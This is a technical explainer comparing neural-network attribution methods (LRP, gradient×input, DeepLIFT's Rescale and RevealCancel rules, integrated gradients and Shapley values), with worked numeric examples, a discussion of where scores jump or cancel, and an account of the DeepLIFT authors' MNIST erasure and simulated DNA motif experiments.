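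In the threshold example at x = 10.1, LRP divides a relevance of 0.1 by a pre-activation of 0.1. It gives 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias, as gradient×input does. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes the bias in LRP as a constant neuron whose share of the relevance is trapped because there is no lower neuron to receive it. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, add that the inputs' relevances therefore sum exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check an LRP implementation.

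Near the threshold, a stabilizer of ε = 0.1 turns the jump into a steep climb, with the score of x at 0.91 when x = 10.01, 5.05 at 10.1 and 14.7 at 15. But some relevance is lost: at 10.1 the scores of x and the bias add up to only 0.05, half the output. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used this value of ε in every layer of ReLU networks trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion. The scores still resembled gradient×input, but the paper reports that the large ε damped units with small pre-activations and gave a smoother result. Arras and colleagues prefer to compute the basic rule through gradient×input because it involves no fraction and needs no stabilizer, whose size they call somewhat arbitrary. In the threshold example, this would bring back the full jump.

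The preprint claims this equivalence between LRP and gradient×input for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is too broad. The function min(z, 1) is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its derivative is 0, while LRP would still pass its relevance back. Ancona and colleagues prove that basic LRP is the same as gradient×input with each nonlinear function's derivative replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. The two methods therefore match when this ratio equals the derivative, as it does for a ReLU, where both are 1 above zero and 0 below it.

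The equivalence also doesn't cover every version of LRP. Arras and colleagues note that other rules work better for the convolutional layers of image models. One of them, LRP-α₁β₀, divides relevance only among the positive terms of the pre-activation. In the threshold example, it leaves out the bias of −10 and assigns the whole output to x, so x gets the same scores as under DeepLIFT, 0.1 at x = 10.1 and 5 at x = 15.

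In the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues tested gradient×input but not LRP, because they knew of no LRP software that ran on graphics processors. Their results are still evidence against LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks, but not against rules such as LRP-α₁β₀.

### When DeepLIFT gives the same scores too

DeepLIFT's multiplier for a nonlinear function is (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰), where z⁰ is the reference pre-activation. If z⁰ and f(0) are both 0, this is f(z)/z, the ratio that basic LRP uses. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods agree throughout a network if the reference is all zeros, the network has no biases and every nonlinear function has f(0) = 0, since every unit's reference activation is then 0. If the nonlinear functions are also all ReLUs, gradient×input gives the same scores.

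The sigmoid doesn't meet the last condition, since σ(0) is 0.5. At z = 0.01, the LRP ratio is about 50, while the Rescale multiplier with a reference of 0 is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that basic LRP gave no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid functions, and they suspect these large ratios are the reason.

In ReLU networks without biases, DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference is no better than gradient×input, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DeepLIFT avoids sudden jumps.

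### Where the Rescale scores are continuous, and where they jump

Shrikumar and colleagues argue that, because the difference-from-reference is continuous, DeepLIFT avoids the jumps that biases cause. In a ReLU network with one input, the DeepLIFT score cannot jump, because summation-to-delta gives that input the whole change in the output, and the output is continuous.

With several inputs, the total is still continuous, but the split depends on the multipliers, which could jump even when the total doesn't. Whether they do can be worked out from the published rule. For a ReLU, the multiplier is

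m = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

If z⁰ is not 0, m has no jumps. Its numerator and denominator both change continuously with z, so m could only jump where the denominator is 0, at z = z⁰. There m approaches the ReLU's derivative, which exists everywhere except at z = 0. In the threshold example, z⁰ is −10, and m stays at 0 until z reaches 0, then rises gradually. The scores of a network of weighted sums and ReLUs also have no jumps if no unit's reference pre-activation is 0, because they are built from these multipliers by adding and multiplying.

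If z⁰ is 0, the multiplier is ReLU(z)/z, which is 1 for any positive z and 0 for any negative z, however close to zero. For example, the unit h = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) with a reference of (0, 0) has z⁰ = 0. With i₁ fixed at 3, the scores are 3 and −2.99 at i₂ = 2.99, but 0 and 0 at i₂ = 3.01, even though the output only drops from 0.01 to 0. Gradient×input gives identical scores here, so it makes the same jump at the threshold.

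Falling back on the derivative doesn't help at i₂ = 3, where Δz is 0. The ratio approaches 1 from one side and 0 from the other, so it has no limit there. Any multiplier would satisfy summation-to-delta, because the two scores would cancel. Captum's code treats the ReLU's derivative at 0 as 0, so both inputs get a score of 0.

Even a small bias removes the jump, though the scores can still change quickly. The table compares the unit with one that has a bias of 0.1, again with i₁ = 3 and a reference of (0, 0):

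| i₂ | Scores for ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | Scores for ReLU(i₁ − i₂ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 3 and −2.9 | 3 and −2.9 |
| 3.1 | 0 and 0 | 3 and −3.1 |
| 3.2 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and −1.6 |
| 3.3 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1.1 |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | 0.3 and −0.4 |

With the bias, the score of i₁ halves as i₂ goes from 3.1 to 3.2, while the output stays at 0. The change is continuous, but it would look much like a jump to someone comparing two similar inputs.

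Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that DeepLIFT's scores are stable under small changes to the input as long as no unit switches on or off. Their proof assumes that the multipliers are constant until a unit switches, which is not true of the Rescale rule. In the threshold example, the ReLU is on at both x = 10.1 and x = 15, yet the multiplier rises from 0.0099 to 0.333. Their condition is also stricter than necessary, because the Rescale score of x does not jump when x crosses the threshold at 10. A unit that switches on or off makes the scores jump only if its reference pre-activation is exactly 0.

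A user can check for this problem before trusting the scores. DeepLIFT already stores every reference pre-activation, so the user can look for ReLUs where that value is at or very near 0.

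## A network that computes the smaller of two inputs: the RevealCancel rule

The unit ReLU(i₁ − i₂), whose Rescale scores jump when i₂ overtakes i₁, is also the core of a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

z = i₁ − i₂

h = ReLU(z)

o = i₁ − h

If i₁ is the larger input, h is the amount by which it exceeds i₂, so subtracting h from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₁ is smaller, h is 0 and the output is i₁. Either way, o = min(i₁, i₂). Shrikumar and colleagues use this network to show a case where the Rescale rule gives misleading results. Their reference input is (0, 0), which makes every unit 0.

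On the input (3, 1), z and h are both 2 and the output is 1. The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is 2/2 = 1. The input i₁ contributes +3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, so its score is 0. The input i₂ reaches the output only through the ReLU, so its multiplier is (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1 and its score is 1.

The Rescale rule therefore gives i₂ all the credit, even though returning either input alone to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues trace the mistake to a dependency that the rule ignores. Raising i₂ to 1 lowered h from 3 to 2 only because i₁ had already raised h. With i₁ at 0, the ReLU would have stayed at 0 and i₂ would have contributed nothing.

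Gradients give the same answer. At (3, 1), the derivative of the output is 0 for i₁ and 1 for i₂, so the gradient×input scores are 0 and 1. Integrated gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), where i₁ is always larger, so the gradient is constant and the scores are again 0 and 1. Guided backpropagation also gives a nonzero score to only one input, but that input is i₁, because the method drops the negative signal that arrives at the ReLU and leaves only the direct route from i₁ to the output.

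The jump in the ReLU's Rescale scores also appears in the whole network's scores. With i₁ fixed at 3, the scores for i₁ and i₂ are 0 and 2.99 when i₂ is 2.99, but 3 and 0 when i₂ is 3.01.

### Positive and negative parts

On the input (3, 1), the pre-activation z rose by 2 because i₁ pushed it up by 3 and i₂ pulled it down by 1. The Rescale rule uses only the total, so it would calculate the same multiplier if one input had pushed z up by 2 and nothing had pulled it down. The RevealCancel rule keeps the two amounts apart. For this purpose, Shrikumar and colleagues split every unit's difference-from-reference into a positive and a negative part:

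Δx = Δx⁺ + Δx⁻

Each part has its own multiplier, and the unit's contribution score is the sum of the two parts' contributions. Under the Rescale rule both parts have the same multiplier, so the earlier examples did not need to separate them.

The parts of a weighted sum come from the signs of its terms. For y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

Δy⁺ = Σᵢ 1{wᵢΔxᵢ > 0} × wᵢΔxᵢ

Δy⁻ = Σᵢ 1{wᵢΔxᵢ < 0} × wᵢΔxᵢ

The symbol 1{…} is an indicator function, which equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Terms that push y up go into Δy⁺ and terms that pull it down go into Δy⁻. The multipliers follow directly:

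m(xᵢ⁺, y⁺) = m(xᵢ⁻, y⁺) = 1{wᵢΔxᵢ > 0} × wᵢ

m(xᵢ⁺, y⁻) = m(xᵢ⁻, y⁻) = 1{wᵢΔxᵢ < 0} × wᵢ

This is the signed version of the Linear rule. It sorts each term by its overall sign, even if the unit behind the term has parts of both signs. Suppose a hidden unit has parts of +5 and −2, so its difference-from-reference is 3. With a weight of 2, its term is +6, and Δy⁺ receives both +10 and −4. With a weight of −2, its term is −6, and Δy⁻ receives both −10 and +4. The positive part of a unit can therefore contain negative contributions from earlier layers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019), a study of methods that modify backpropagation, also points out that positive and negative relevance can influence each other under this rule as they pass back through the network.

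The rule needs a special case for Δxᵢ = 0, where both indicators are 0. If Δxᵢ⁺ = 2 and Δxᵢ⁻ = −2, multipliers of 0 would still satisfy summation-to-delta, but the inputs that produced those parts would get no credit through xᵢ. DeepLIFT therefore sets all four multipliers to 0.5wᵢ. With a weight of 1, the +2 adds 1 to both Δy⁺ and Δy⁻, and the −2 subtracts 1 from both. The net contribution to each part of Δy is still 0, but the inputs can now receive credit.

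### The RevealCancel rule

For a nonlinear function h = f(z) with reference pre-activation z⁰, the rule defines the two parts of the output as

Δh⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δh⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

and the multipliers as

m(z⁺, h⁺) = Δh⁺ / Δz⁺

m(z⁻, h⁻) = Δh⁻ / Δz⁻

Δh⁺ is the effect of adding the positive part, averaged over adding it before and after the negative part. Δh⁻ is the same average for the negative part. Adding both parts in either order changes the function's value from f(z⁰) to f(z), so Δh⁺ and Δh⁻ always add up to Δh.

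For the ReLU in the min network at (3, 1), z⁰ is 0, Δz⁺ is 3 and Δz⁻ is −1:

| | Effect of the positive part | Effect of the negative part |
|---|---|---|
| Positive part added first | 3 | −1 |
| Negative part added first | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Multiplier | 2.5 / 3 = 5/6 | −0.5 / −1 = 1/2 |

If the negative part comes first, it has no effect, because the ReLU's output is already 0 and can't go lower. The positive part then has to cancel the −1 before the output rises above 0, so it adds only 2.

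The backward pass works as before, except that each input uses the multiplier of the part it belongs to:

- The direct route gives i₁ a contribution of +3. Its route through the ReLU gives (−1) × 5/6 × 3 = −2.5. Its score is 0.5.
- The input i₂ lowered z by 1, which belongs to the negative part. Its score is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 0.5.

The scores add up to the output of 1, and both inputs now receive part of it. For any two positive inputs, the same calculation gives each a score of half the smaller input. The scores also no longer jump when i₂ passes i₁. With i₁ at 3, they are 1.495 each when i₂ is 2.99 and 1.5 each when it is 3.01.

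If all the terms of a pre-activation have the same sign, one of the two parts is 0 and the formulas reduce to the Rescale rule. RevealCancel therefore solves the saturation and threshold examples the same way Rescale does, with the same weaknesses. In the saturated network with inputs of 3 and 1, both terms lower the pre-activation, so the scores are still 0.75 and 0.25.

RevealCancel evaluates the nonlinear function at four points instead of two and uses two multipliers per unit instead of one, but it still takes a single backward pass. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes an R package that offers both rules. The package's code, *Deep learning important features (DeepLift)*, uses Rescale by default.

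### Shapley values for two groups

RevealCancel averages each part's effect over the two orders in which the parts can be added, which is the definition of a Shapley value with two players. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore present the rule as an improved approximation of the Shapley values. However, the players are the positive and negative parts of one unit's pre-activation, not the network's inputs. In the min network at (3, 1), each part comes from a single input, so the scores of 0.5 are the exact Shapley values.

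With three inputs, the approximation becomes visible. Take

y = ReLU(a + b − c)

with all inputs at 0 on the reference and a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2 on the actual input. The output rises from 0 to 2. For the exact Shapley values, the three inputs can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Effect of a | Effect of b | Effect of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 2 | −1 |
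| b, a, c | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.83 | 2.33 | −1.17 |

RevealCancel puts a and b into one group, with a total of +4, and c into the other. The group of a and b adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 3, so its multiplier is 3/4. The effect of c is −2 if it comes second and 0 if it comes first, so its average is −1 and its multiplier is 1/2. The rule then divides the 3 between a and b in proportion to their sizes:

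| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| RevealCancel | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | 2 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.83 | 2.33 | −1.17 | 2 |

RevealCancel comes much closer than Rescale, but its grouped calculation leaves out the orders in which c is added between a and b, so it understates the effect of c. When c is added after a but before b, for example, it can cancel a, which gives c an effect of −1.

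Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, describe both rules in terms of Shapley values. The Rescale rule calculates an exact Shapley value for the pre-activation as a whole, which is trivial because there is only one player, and then spreads it over the inputs in proportion to their terms. RevealCancel does the same for two players. They tested the rules on the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with a reference of zeros and 100 random inputs with values between −1000 and 1000, and measured the mean absolute difference from the exact Shapley values. A modified rule called RevealCancel^Mean was far more accurate than Rescale and modestly more accurate than the original RevealCancel. A test on a single ReLU with four inputs is weak evidence about deep networks, and Chen and colleagues ask for more tests of RevealCancel, since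 they used Rescale in most of their other experiments.

The threshold that separates the groups can be a number other than zero. In the saturated network with inputs of 3 and 1, the terms are −3 and −1. A threshold of −2 would put them in separate groups, and each input would get its exact Shapley value of 0.5.

More groups would also help, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, define a k-partition approximation, which sorts a unit's inputs into K groups, calculates exact Shapley values for the groups and divides each group's value among its members. Rescale is the case K = 1 and RevealCancel the case K = 2. Calculating exact Shapley values for the groups requires the function's value for every combination of groups, so Rescale needs 2 values, RevealCancel needs 4 and three groups need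 8. A unit with 100 inputs, each in its own group, would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Even that would give exact Shapley values only for one unit at a time. The chain rule would still pass the scores back through the rest of the network in fixed proportions, which Chen and colleagues (2019) call an approximation.

Algebra shows another difference between the rules. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) expands the output into terms that depend on one input and terms that depend on several together, and asks how each method divides the shared terms. A cubic function, f(z) = z³ with z⁰ = 0, makes this easy to follow. Write P for the positive part and N for the negative part:

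(P + N)³ = P³ + 3P²N + 3PN² + N³

Both rules assign P³ to the positive part and N³ to the negative part. RevealCancel divides each of the mixed terms, 3P²N and 3PN², equally between the two parts. Rescale divides them in proportion to the powers of P and N, so the positive part gets two thirds of 3P²N and one third of 3PN². With P = 3 and N = −1, the output is 8, which RevealCancel splits into 18 and −10, and Rescale into 12 and −4. Within each group, RevealCancel divides by the same rule as Rescale. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also describes RevealCancel as sorting the contributions into two groups and calculating the attributions in each group separately.

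### The dispute over the min function

Shrikumar and colleagues treat the scores of 0 and 1 for min(3, 1) as a failure. Sundararajan and colleagues disagree, using the same function with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, which they call the critical variable, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each input. They write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

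The two answers fit different questions. Suppose i₁ is a number of left gloves and i₂ a number of right gloves, so that min(i₁, i₂) is the number of complete pairs. Someone with three left gloves and one right glove has one pair. If the owner wants to know which kind of glove limits the number of pairs, scores of 0 for the left gloves and 1 for the right glove fit, because only another right glove would make another pair.

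If we instead ask why the owner has a pair at all, compared with someone who has no gloves, the answer is that both kinds were necessary. Whichever kind is added second completes the pair, so averaging over the two orders gives each kind a score of 0.5. RevealCancel gives these same scores for (3, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 3), so they don't show which kind is scarce.

DeepLIFT is meant to explain the difference between an input and a reference, which is closer to the second question. A biologist looking for every DNA pattern that a prediction depends on would be misled if a pattern scored 0 even though removing it would destroy the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues had this use in mind, and their experiments with handwritten digits and DNA test whether the extra credit helps in practice. The answer from integrated gradients may be more useful to an engineer who wants to know which input to adjust.

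Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection to Shapley values. Switching features one at a time creates mixtures of the actual input and the reference, and some of these may look unlike anything in the network's training data. They suspect this could distort the attributions. RevealCancel never runs the network on such a mixture, but it has a related problem inside the network because it evaluates a nonlinear function with only the positive or only the negative part of its input present. If both parts come from hidden units that respond to the same feature, no input could produce one without the other.

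### Evidence that cancels out

In the min network, cancellation hid an input that the output depended on. It can also hide every input at once. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give the example of a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

y = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ = 1 means the patient has chest pain, and x₂ = 1 means the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart problem less likely. When both are 1 and the reference is (0, 0), the pre-activation is −0.1 and the output is 0. The Rescale rule, integrated gradients and gradient×input all give both symptoms a score of 0, as if neither had affected the output.

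RevealCancel gives chest pain a score of 0.45 and the other symptom −0.45, the averages of their effects over the two possible orders. If chest pain comes first, it adds 0.9 and the other symptom then cancels that 0.9. If the other symptom comes first, neither has any effect.

Such conflicts are common. Dejl and colleagues examined multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of fully connected layers, and found that an average of 49% of the units had conflicts that gradient-based methods miss. They count the Rescale rule as a gradient-based method.

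Dejl and colleagues nevertheless consider RevealCancel too weak. Without x₂, the output would have been 0.9, so in their view a score of 0.45 understates the conflict. They define a stricter property, local conflict awareness, which requires a cancelled input's score to be at least as large as the effect that was cancelled. RevealCancel lacks this property because its average includes the order in which there is nothing yet to cancel. Their own method, CAFE, can be set to report the full 0.9 and −0.9. Both pairs of scores add up to 0, so both satisfy summation-to-delta. The choice between them depends on whether a score should measure an input's largest possible effect or its average effect. Their experiments don't compare CAFE with RevealCancel, because they tested DeepLIFT only with the Rescale rule.

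Another of their examples is a network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. It can be written as

y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

On the input (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), RevealCancel gives both inputs a score of 0. Each input gets −0.5 through one ReLU and +0.5 through the other, and these cancel. Dejl and colleagues list this as a failure to show the conflict. However, the exact Shapley values are also 0, because switching x₁ on lowers the output by 1 if it happens before x₂ is switched on and raises it by 1 if it happens after. Any method that reports a single average per input loses this information, whereas CAFE reports a positive and a negative score for each input.

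RevealCancel has a clearer advantage with functions that fall in one range and rise in another. One of these is the GELU, which many transformers use in place of the ReLU. It equals z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and it dips slightly below 0 for negative z. Dejl and colleagues apply the methods to a GELU unit with a reference of (1, 1) and an input of (2, 2). These weights reproduce their numbers:

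y = GELU(50x₁ − 51x₂)

The pre-activation moves from −1 to −2, and the output rises by only 0.11, from −0.16 to −0.05. Because the function falls as z increases over this range, the Rescale multiplier is negative. Rescale therefore gives x₁ a score of −5.66, although raising x₁ alone would have increased the output by about 49. It gives x₂ a score of 5.77, although raising x₂ alone could never increase the output by more than 0.16. RevealCancel gives 24.56 and −24.44, which are averages of changes that the inputs can cause. The score of x₁ now has the right sign. The score of x₂ is negative because x₂ cancels the large rise from x₁ when x₂ comes second, and this outweighs the rise of 0.16 that x₂ causes on its own. Both scores are still so much larger than the change of 0.11 that a reader who sees them without the total could easily think the output had changed a lot.

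### Noise that never crosses a threshold

Shrikumar and colleagues warn that RevealCancel can give scores to noise. Inputs that leave a unit below its threshold may be irrelevant, and the Rescale rule gives them a score of 0 when the unit is off on both the reference and the actual input. RevealCancel may give them a nonzero score because it also includes the effect the positive part would have had alone.

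Consider a unit with 40 inputs and a bias of −2. Half of the inputs raise its pre-activation by 0.5 each and the other half lower it by 0.5 each, as random fluctuations might. The positive part is 10 and the negative part is −10. The pre-activation stays at −2, and the unit stays off. Yet the positive part alone would have raised the pre-activation to 8. RevealCancel therefore calculates

Δh⁺ = ½(8 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 4

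Δh⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 8) = −4

and gives 20 inputs a contribution of 0.2 and the other 20 a contribution of −0.2. They add up to 0, as they should, but a heat map would show activity at 40 places where nothing happened.

The effect depends on how large the positive part is. If the same 40 inputs each moved the pre-activation by only 0.1, the positive part would be 2, just enough to bring the pre-activation to 0, and all the scores would be 0. A unit with many inputs is more prone to this effect than a unit with few, because its small positive terms can add up to more than the threshold.

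The calculation is the same as for the chest pain. In both cases a unit stayed off because its inputs cancelled, and the formulas don't distinguish conflicting evidence from noise. The user has to decide which is more likely in a given layer. Shrikumar and colleagues do this in their DNA experiment, where they try Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, which combines them.

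### Where the RevealCancel scores jump

When inputs feed directly into a single ReLU, their RevealCancel scores have no jumps, even if the reference pre-activation is 0. An input switches groups only when its own term passes through zero. Because a ReLU's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, the input's score is close to zero just before and just after the switch.

Hidden units are different. A hidden unit can have a difference-from-reference close to zero while the inputs behind it have large contributions that cancel. When that difference changes sign, the signed Linear rule moves all of those contributions from one group to the other at once. A calculation with the published rules shows how much this can matter. Take

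u = b − c

y = ReLU(a + u − d)

with all inputs at 0 on the reference. Let a be 2, c be 3 and d be 1, and let b vary around 3:

| b | u | Output | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Score of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.502 | 2.261 | −2.254 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | −1.875 | −0.5 |
| 2.99 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 1.495 | 1.495 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

When u is slightly positive, it belongs to the same group as a. That group raises the ReLU's output by about 2 if it comes first and by about 1 if it comes second. Its multiplier is therefore about 1.5/2 = 0.75, and b gets a score of about 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. When u is slightly negative, it belongs to the same group as d, whose multiplier is 0.5, and b gets about 1.5. At u = 0, the convention of 0.5w applies and b gets the midpoint, 1.875. b's score therefore falls by about a third while b changes by less than one percent.

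The Rescale rule gives b a score of about 3 throughout, because z is well above its reference value of 0 and the multiplier stays at 1. The exact Shapley value of b also changes continuously, and it is 1.83 at b = 3. RevealCancel's scores on both sides of the jump are closer to the Shapley value than Rescale's, so in this example RevealCancel is more accurate but less stable. If b and c fed the ReLU directly, without u in between, b would always belong to the positive group and its score would not jump.

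The same thing can happen when a hidden ReLU switches on. In the heart attack example, the unit's output is 0 but its parts are 0.45 and −0.45. While the unit is off, the next layer applies the convention of 0.5w to both parts. Once its output rises above 0, both parts move together into the positive or the negative group of the next unit, depending on the sign of the weight. The jumps are largest where large contributions almost cancel, which is what RevealCancel was designed to handle.

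## Erased digits and planted DNA motifs: the authors' two experiments

A hand-built network can show that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs in networks trained on data. In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues therefore tested DeepLIFT on two trained networks, one that classifies handwritten digits and one that detects patterns in artificial DNA. In both experiments they compared DeepLIFT with gradient×input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

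### Turning one digit into another

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, white on black, in 28-by-28-pixel images. The experiment's network has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax over the ten digits, and it classifies 99.2% of the test images correctly. It shrinks the image by moving its filters more than one pixel at a time, rather than by max-pooling, a common method that keeps only the largest of several neighboring values. The experiment therefore avoids the max operation, which the paper lists as an open problem for DeepLIFT. The reference for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients is an all-black image.

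The task was to find the pixels to erase so that the network sees a different digit. Suppose an 8 should become a 3. Each pixel i has one score for the class 8 and another for the class 3, and the researchers ranked the pixels by the difference:

Dᵢ = Sᵢ(8) − Sᵢ(3)

A pixel with a large D supports the 8 much more than the 3. The authors erased pixels with positive D, starting with the largest, up to a limit of 157 pixels (20% of the image). Then they ran the network again and measured how much the log-odds of 3 against 8 had risen. They did this for about 1,000 test images of the original digit.

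DeepLIFT with RevealCancel at every layer did best. Using the Rescale rule at some of the layers instead made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, and calculating it with 10 points along the path instead of 5 made no real difference, so a coarse approximation probably did not limit its performance. As an example, the paper shows the 8 on which gradient×input or integrated gradients achieved their biggest change toward a 6, so the authors did not choose the image to favor their own method.

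Guided backpropagation did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this is because it drops negative signals, which a comparison between two classes needs. Another reason may be that they seem to have used its raw scores for the digits, though in the DNA experiment they multiplied the scores by the input because that worked better. Raw scores can be high on black pixels, and erasing a black pixel changes nothing.

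### What the erasure test rewards

Erasing a pixel sets it to black, its reference value, so the test measures the effect of returning a group of pixels to the reference at once. By summation-to-delta, the values of D over all pixels add up to the change in log-odds between the image and a black one. For a smaller group, the sum can differ from the actual change in log-odds when pixels interact. The test shows how well each method handles such interactions for one group per image.

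With a black reference, a black pixel has a difference-from-reference of 0. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient×input all give it a score of 0, so only parts of the digit itself can be erased using their scores. About a fifth of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are not black. The limit of 157 pixels is therefore about the size of the whole digit, and the exact order of the pixels matters less than whether D is positive or negative.

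The paper doesn't explain why RevealCancel does better at this, but the heart attack unit from the previous section suggests a reason. Suppose the logit of the class 3 contains the unit

h = ReLU(0.9r − l)

where r is the amount of ink in the right-hand strokes and l the amount in the left-hand strokes. An 8 has both, so r = l = 1. The left-hand strokes keep the unit off, and h is 0. Leave the logit of the class 8 aside for simplicity. Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient×input all give the left-hand strokes a score of 0 for the class 3, so D is 0 and they stay in the picture. RevealCancel gives them −0.45, so D is 0.45 and the strokes go. Without them, h rises to 0.9, and so do the log-odds of 3 against 8.

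Integrated gradients and gradient×input give similar results on MNIST, so Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation and thresholds rarely cause trouble there. That is plausible. In a ReLU network with no biases and a black reference, gradient×input and the Rescale rule agree, and integrated gradients agrees with them because making the picture brighter never switches a unit on or off. If the biases are small, the three should still nearly agree. RevealCancel can differ from them even without biases, as the unit above shows. The digit experiment is therefore mainly evidence about cancellation and offers little support for choosing the Rescale rule over plain gradients.

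The test also measures importance narrowly, because it can only erase ink. It can turn an 8 into a 3 but not a 3 into an 8, and the empty space on the left of a 3, which distinguishes it from an 8, never gets a score. Because the measurement involves only two classes, a method can do well on an image that the network now classifies as a third digit. A half-erased digit may also look unlike anything in the training data, in which case it is hard to tell whether the network's output for it reveals much about how the network processed the original.

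### The same test on 20 images

The Kundaje Lab published a notebook that reproduces the paper's MNIST results. The other early repeat, from outside the lab, was in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They used the same trained network to repeat the change from 8 to 3 on 20 random images, again erasing 20% of the pixels. They compared the original DeepLIFT, the newer version, and two methods that need no access to the network's inner units, LIME and their own Kernel SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an image. Kernel SHAP weights these copies so that the fitted model approximates the Shapley values.

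The newer DeepLIFT did better than the original. Lundberg and Lee take the results as support for approximating the Shapley values more closely. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, whereas DeepLIFT needs a single backward pass.

The test used only twenty images and the network that the DeepLIFT authors had trained. DeepLIFT explained the centred logits, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the model's output, so differences between their results may not be due to the methods alone. The comparison between the two versions of DeepLIFT doesn't have this problem, and its result agrees with the original experiment.

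It is less clear that RevealCancel won because its scores are close to the true Shapley values. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, say that exact Shapley values can be calculated for at most about 20 to 25 features, so nobody can check the scores against them for 784 pixels. They also point out that the chain rule does not generally hold for Shapley values. RevealCancel could find better pixels to erase even if its scores were some way from the Shapley values.

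### Planting motifs in random DNA

Proteins that regulate genes attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs. In real DNA, nobody knows every motif that matters, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution has missed one. Shrikumar and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own sequences. Each was 200 letters long, with A and T each appearing 30% of the time and C and G each 20%. They planted motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, at random, non-overlapping positions in this random background. They drew each copy from a statistical model of the motif, so the copies varied as they do in nature.

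A network then learned to answer three yes-or-no questions about each sequence:

| Share of sequences | Planted motifs | Both present? | GATA1 present? | TAL1 present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | GATA1 and TAL1 | yes | yes | yes |
| ¼ | GATA1 only | no | yes | no |
| ¼ | TAL1 only | no | no | yes |
| ¼ | none | no | no | no |

The paper says that a sequence received 0 to 3 copies of a given motif. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example*, a tutorial that reuses the data and the network, specifies that a motif had 1 to 3 copies wherever it was present. The paper numbers the tasks 1 to 3 when it describes the design and 0 to 2 when it discusses the results, so "task 1" means the question about both motifs in the design and the question about GATA1 in the results. It is safer to call them the "both" task, the GATA1 task and the TAL1 task.

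The small network has two convolutional layers that scan the sequence, a pooling layer that averages each filter's activation over all positions, and a fully connected layer that combines the averages. Its input has four numbers per position, one for each possible letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The researchers used the background frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) as the reference at every position. They used the same reference for gradient×input and guided backpropagation, multiplying each method's signal by the input's difference from it, so that no method had an advantage.

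To check whether the scores made sense, they found the five best matches to each motif in each test sequence and added up the scores of the letters in each match. They measured each match's strength by its log-odds, which compares how likely the motif model and the random background are to produce those letters. For example, a letter that appears 90% of the time at some position in the motif and 30% of the time in the background adds log 3. A Stanford notebook on the same simulation, *deepexplain vs deeplift*, loads 800 test sequences, which would give 4,000 matches per motif.

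Shrikumar and colleagues expected five things of a good method. For TAL1 they were:

1. TAL1 motifs get high scores on the TAL1 task.
2. They get low scores on the GATA1 task.
3. Stronger matches get higher scores than weaker ones.
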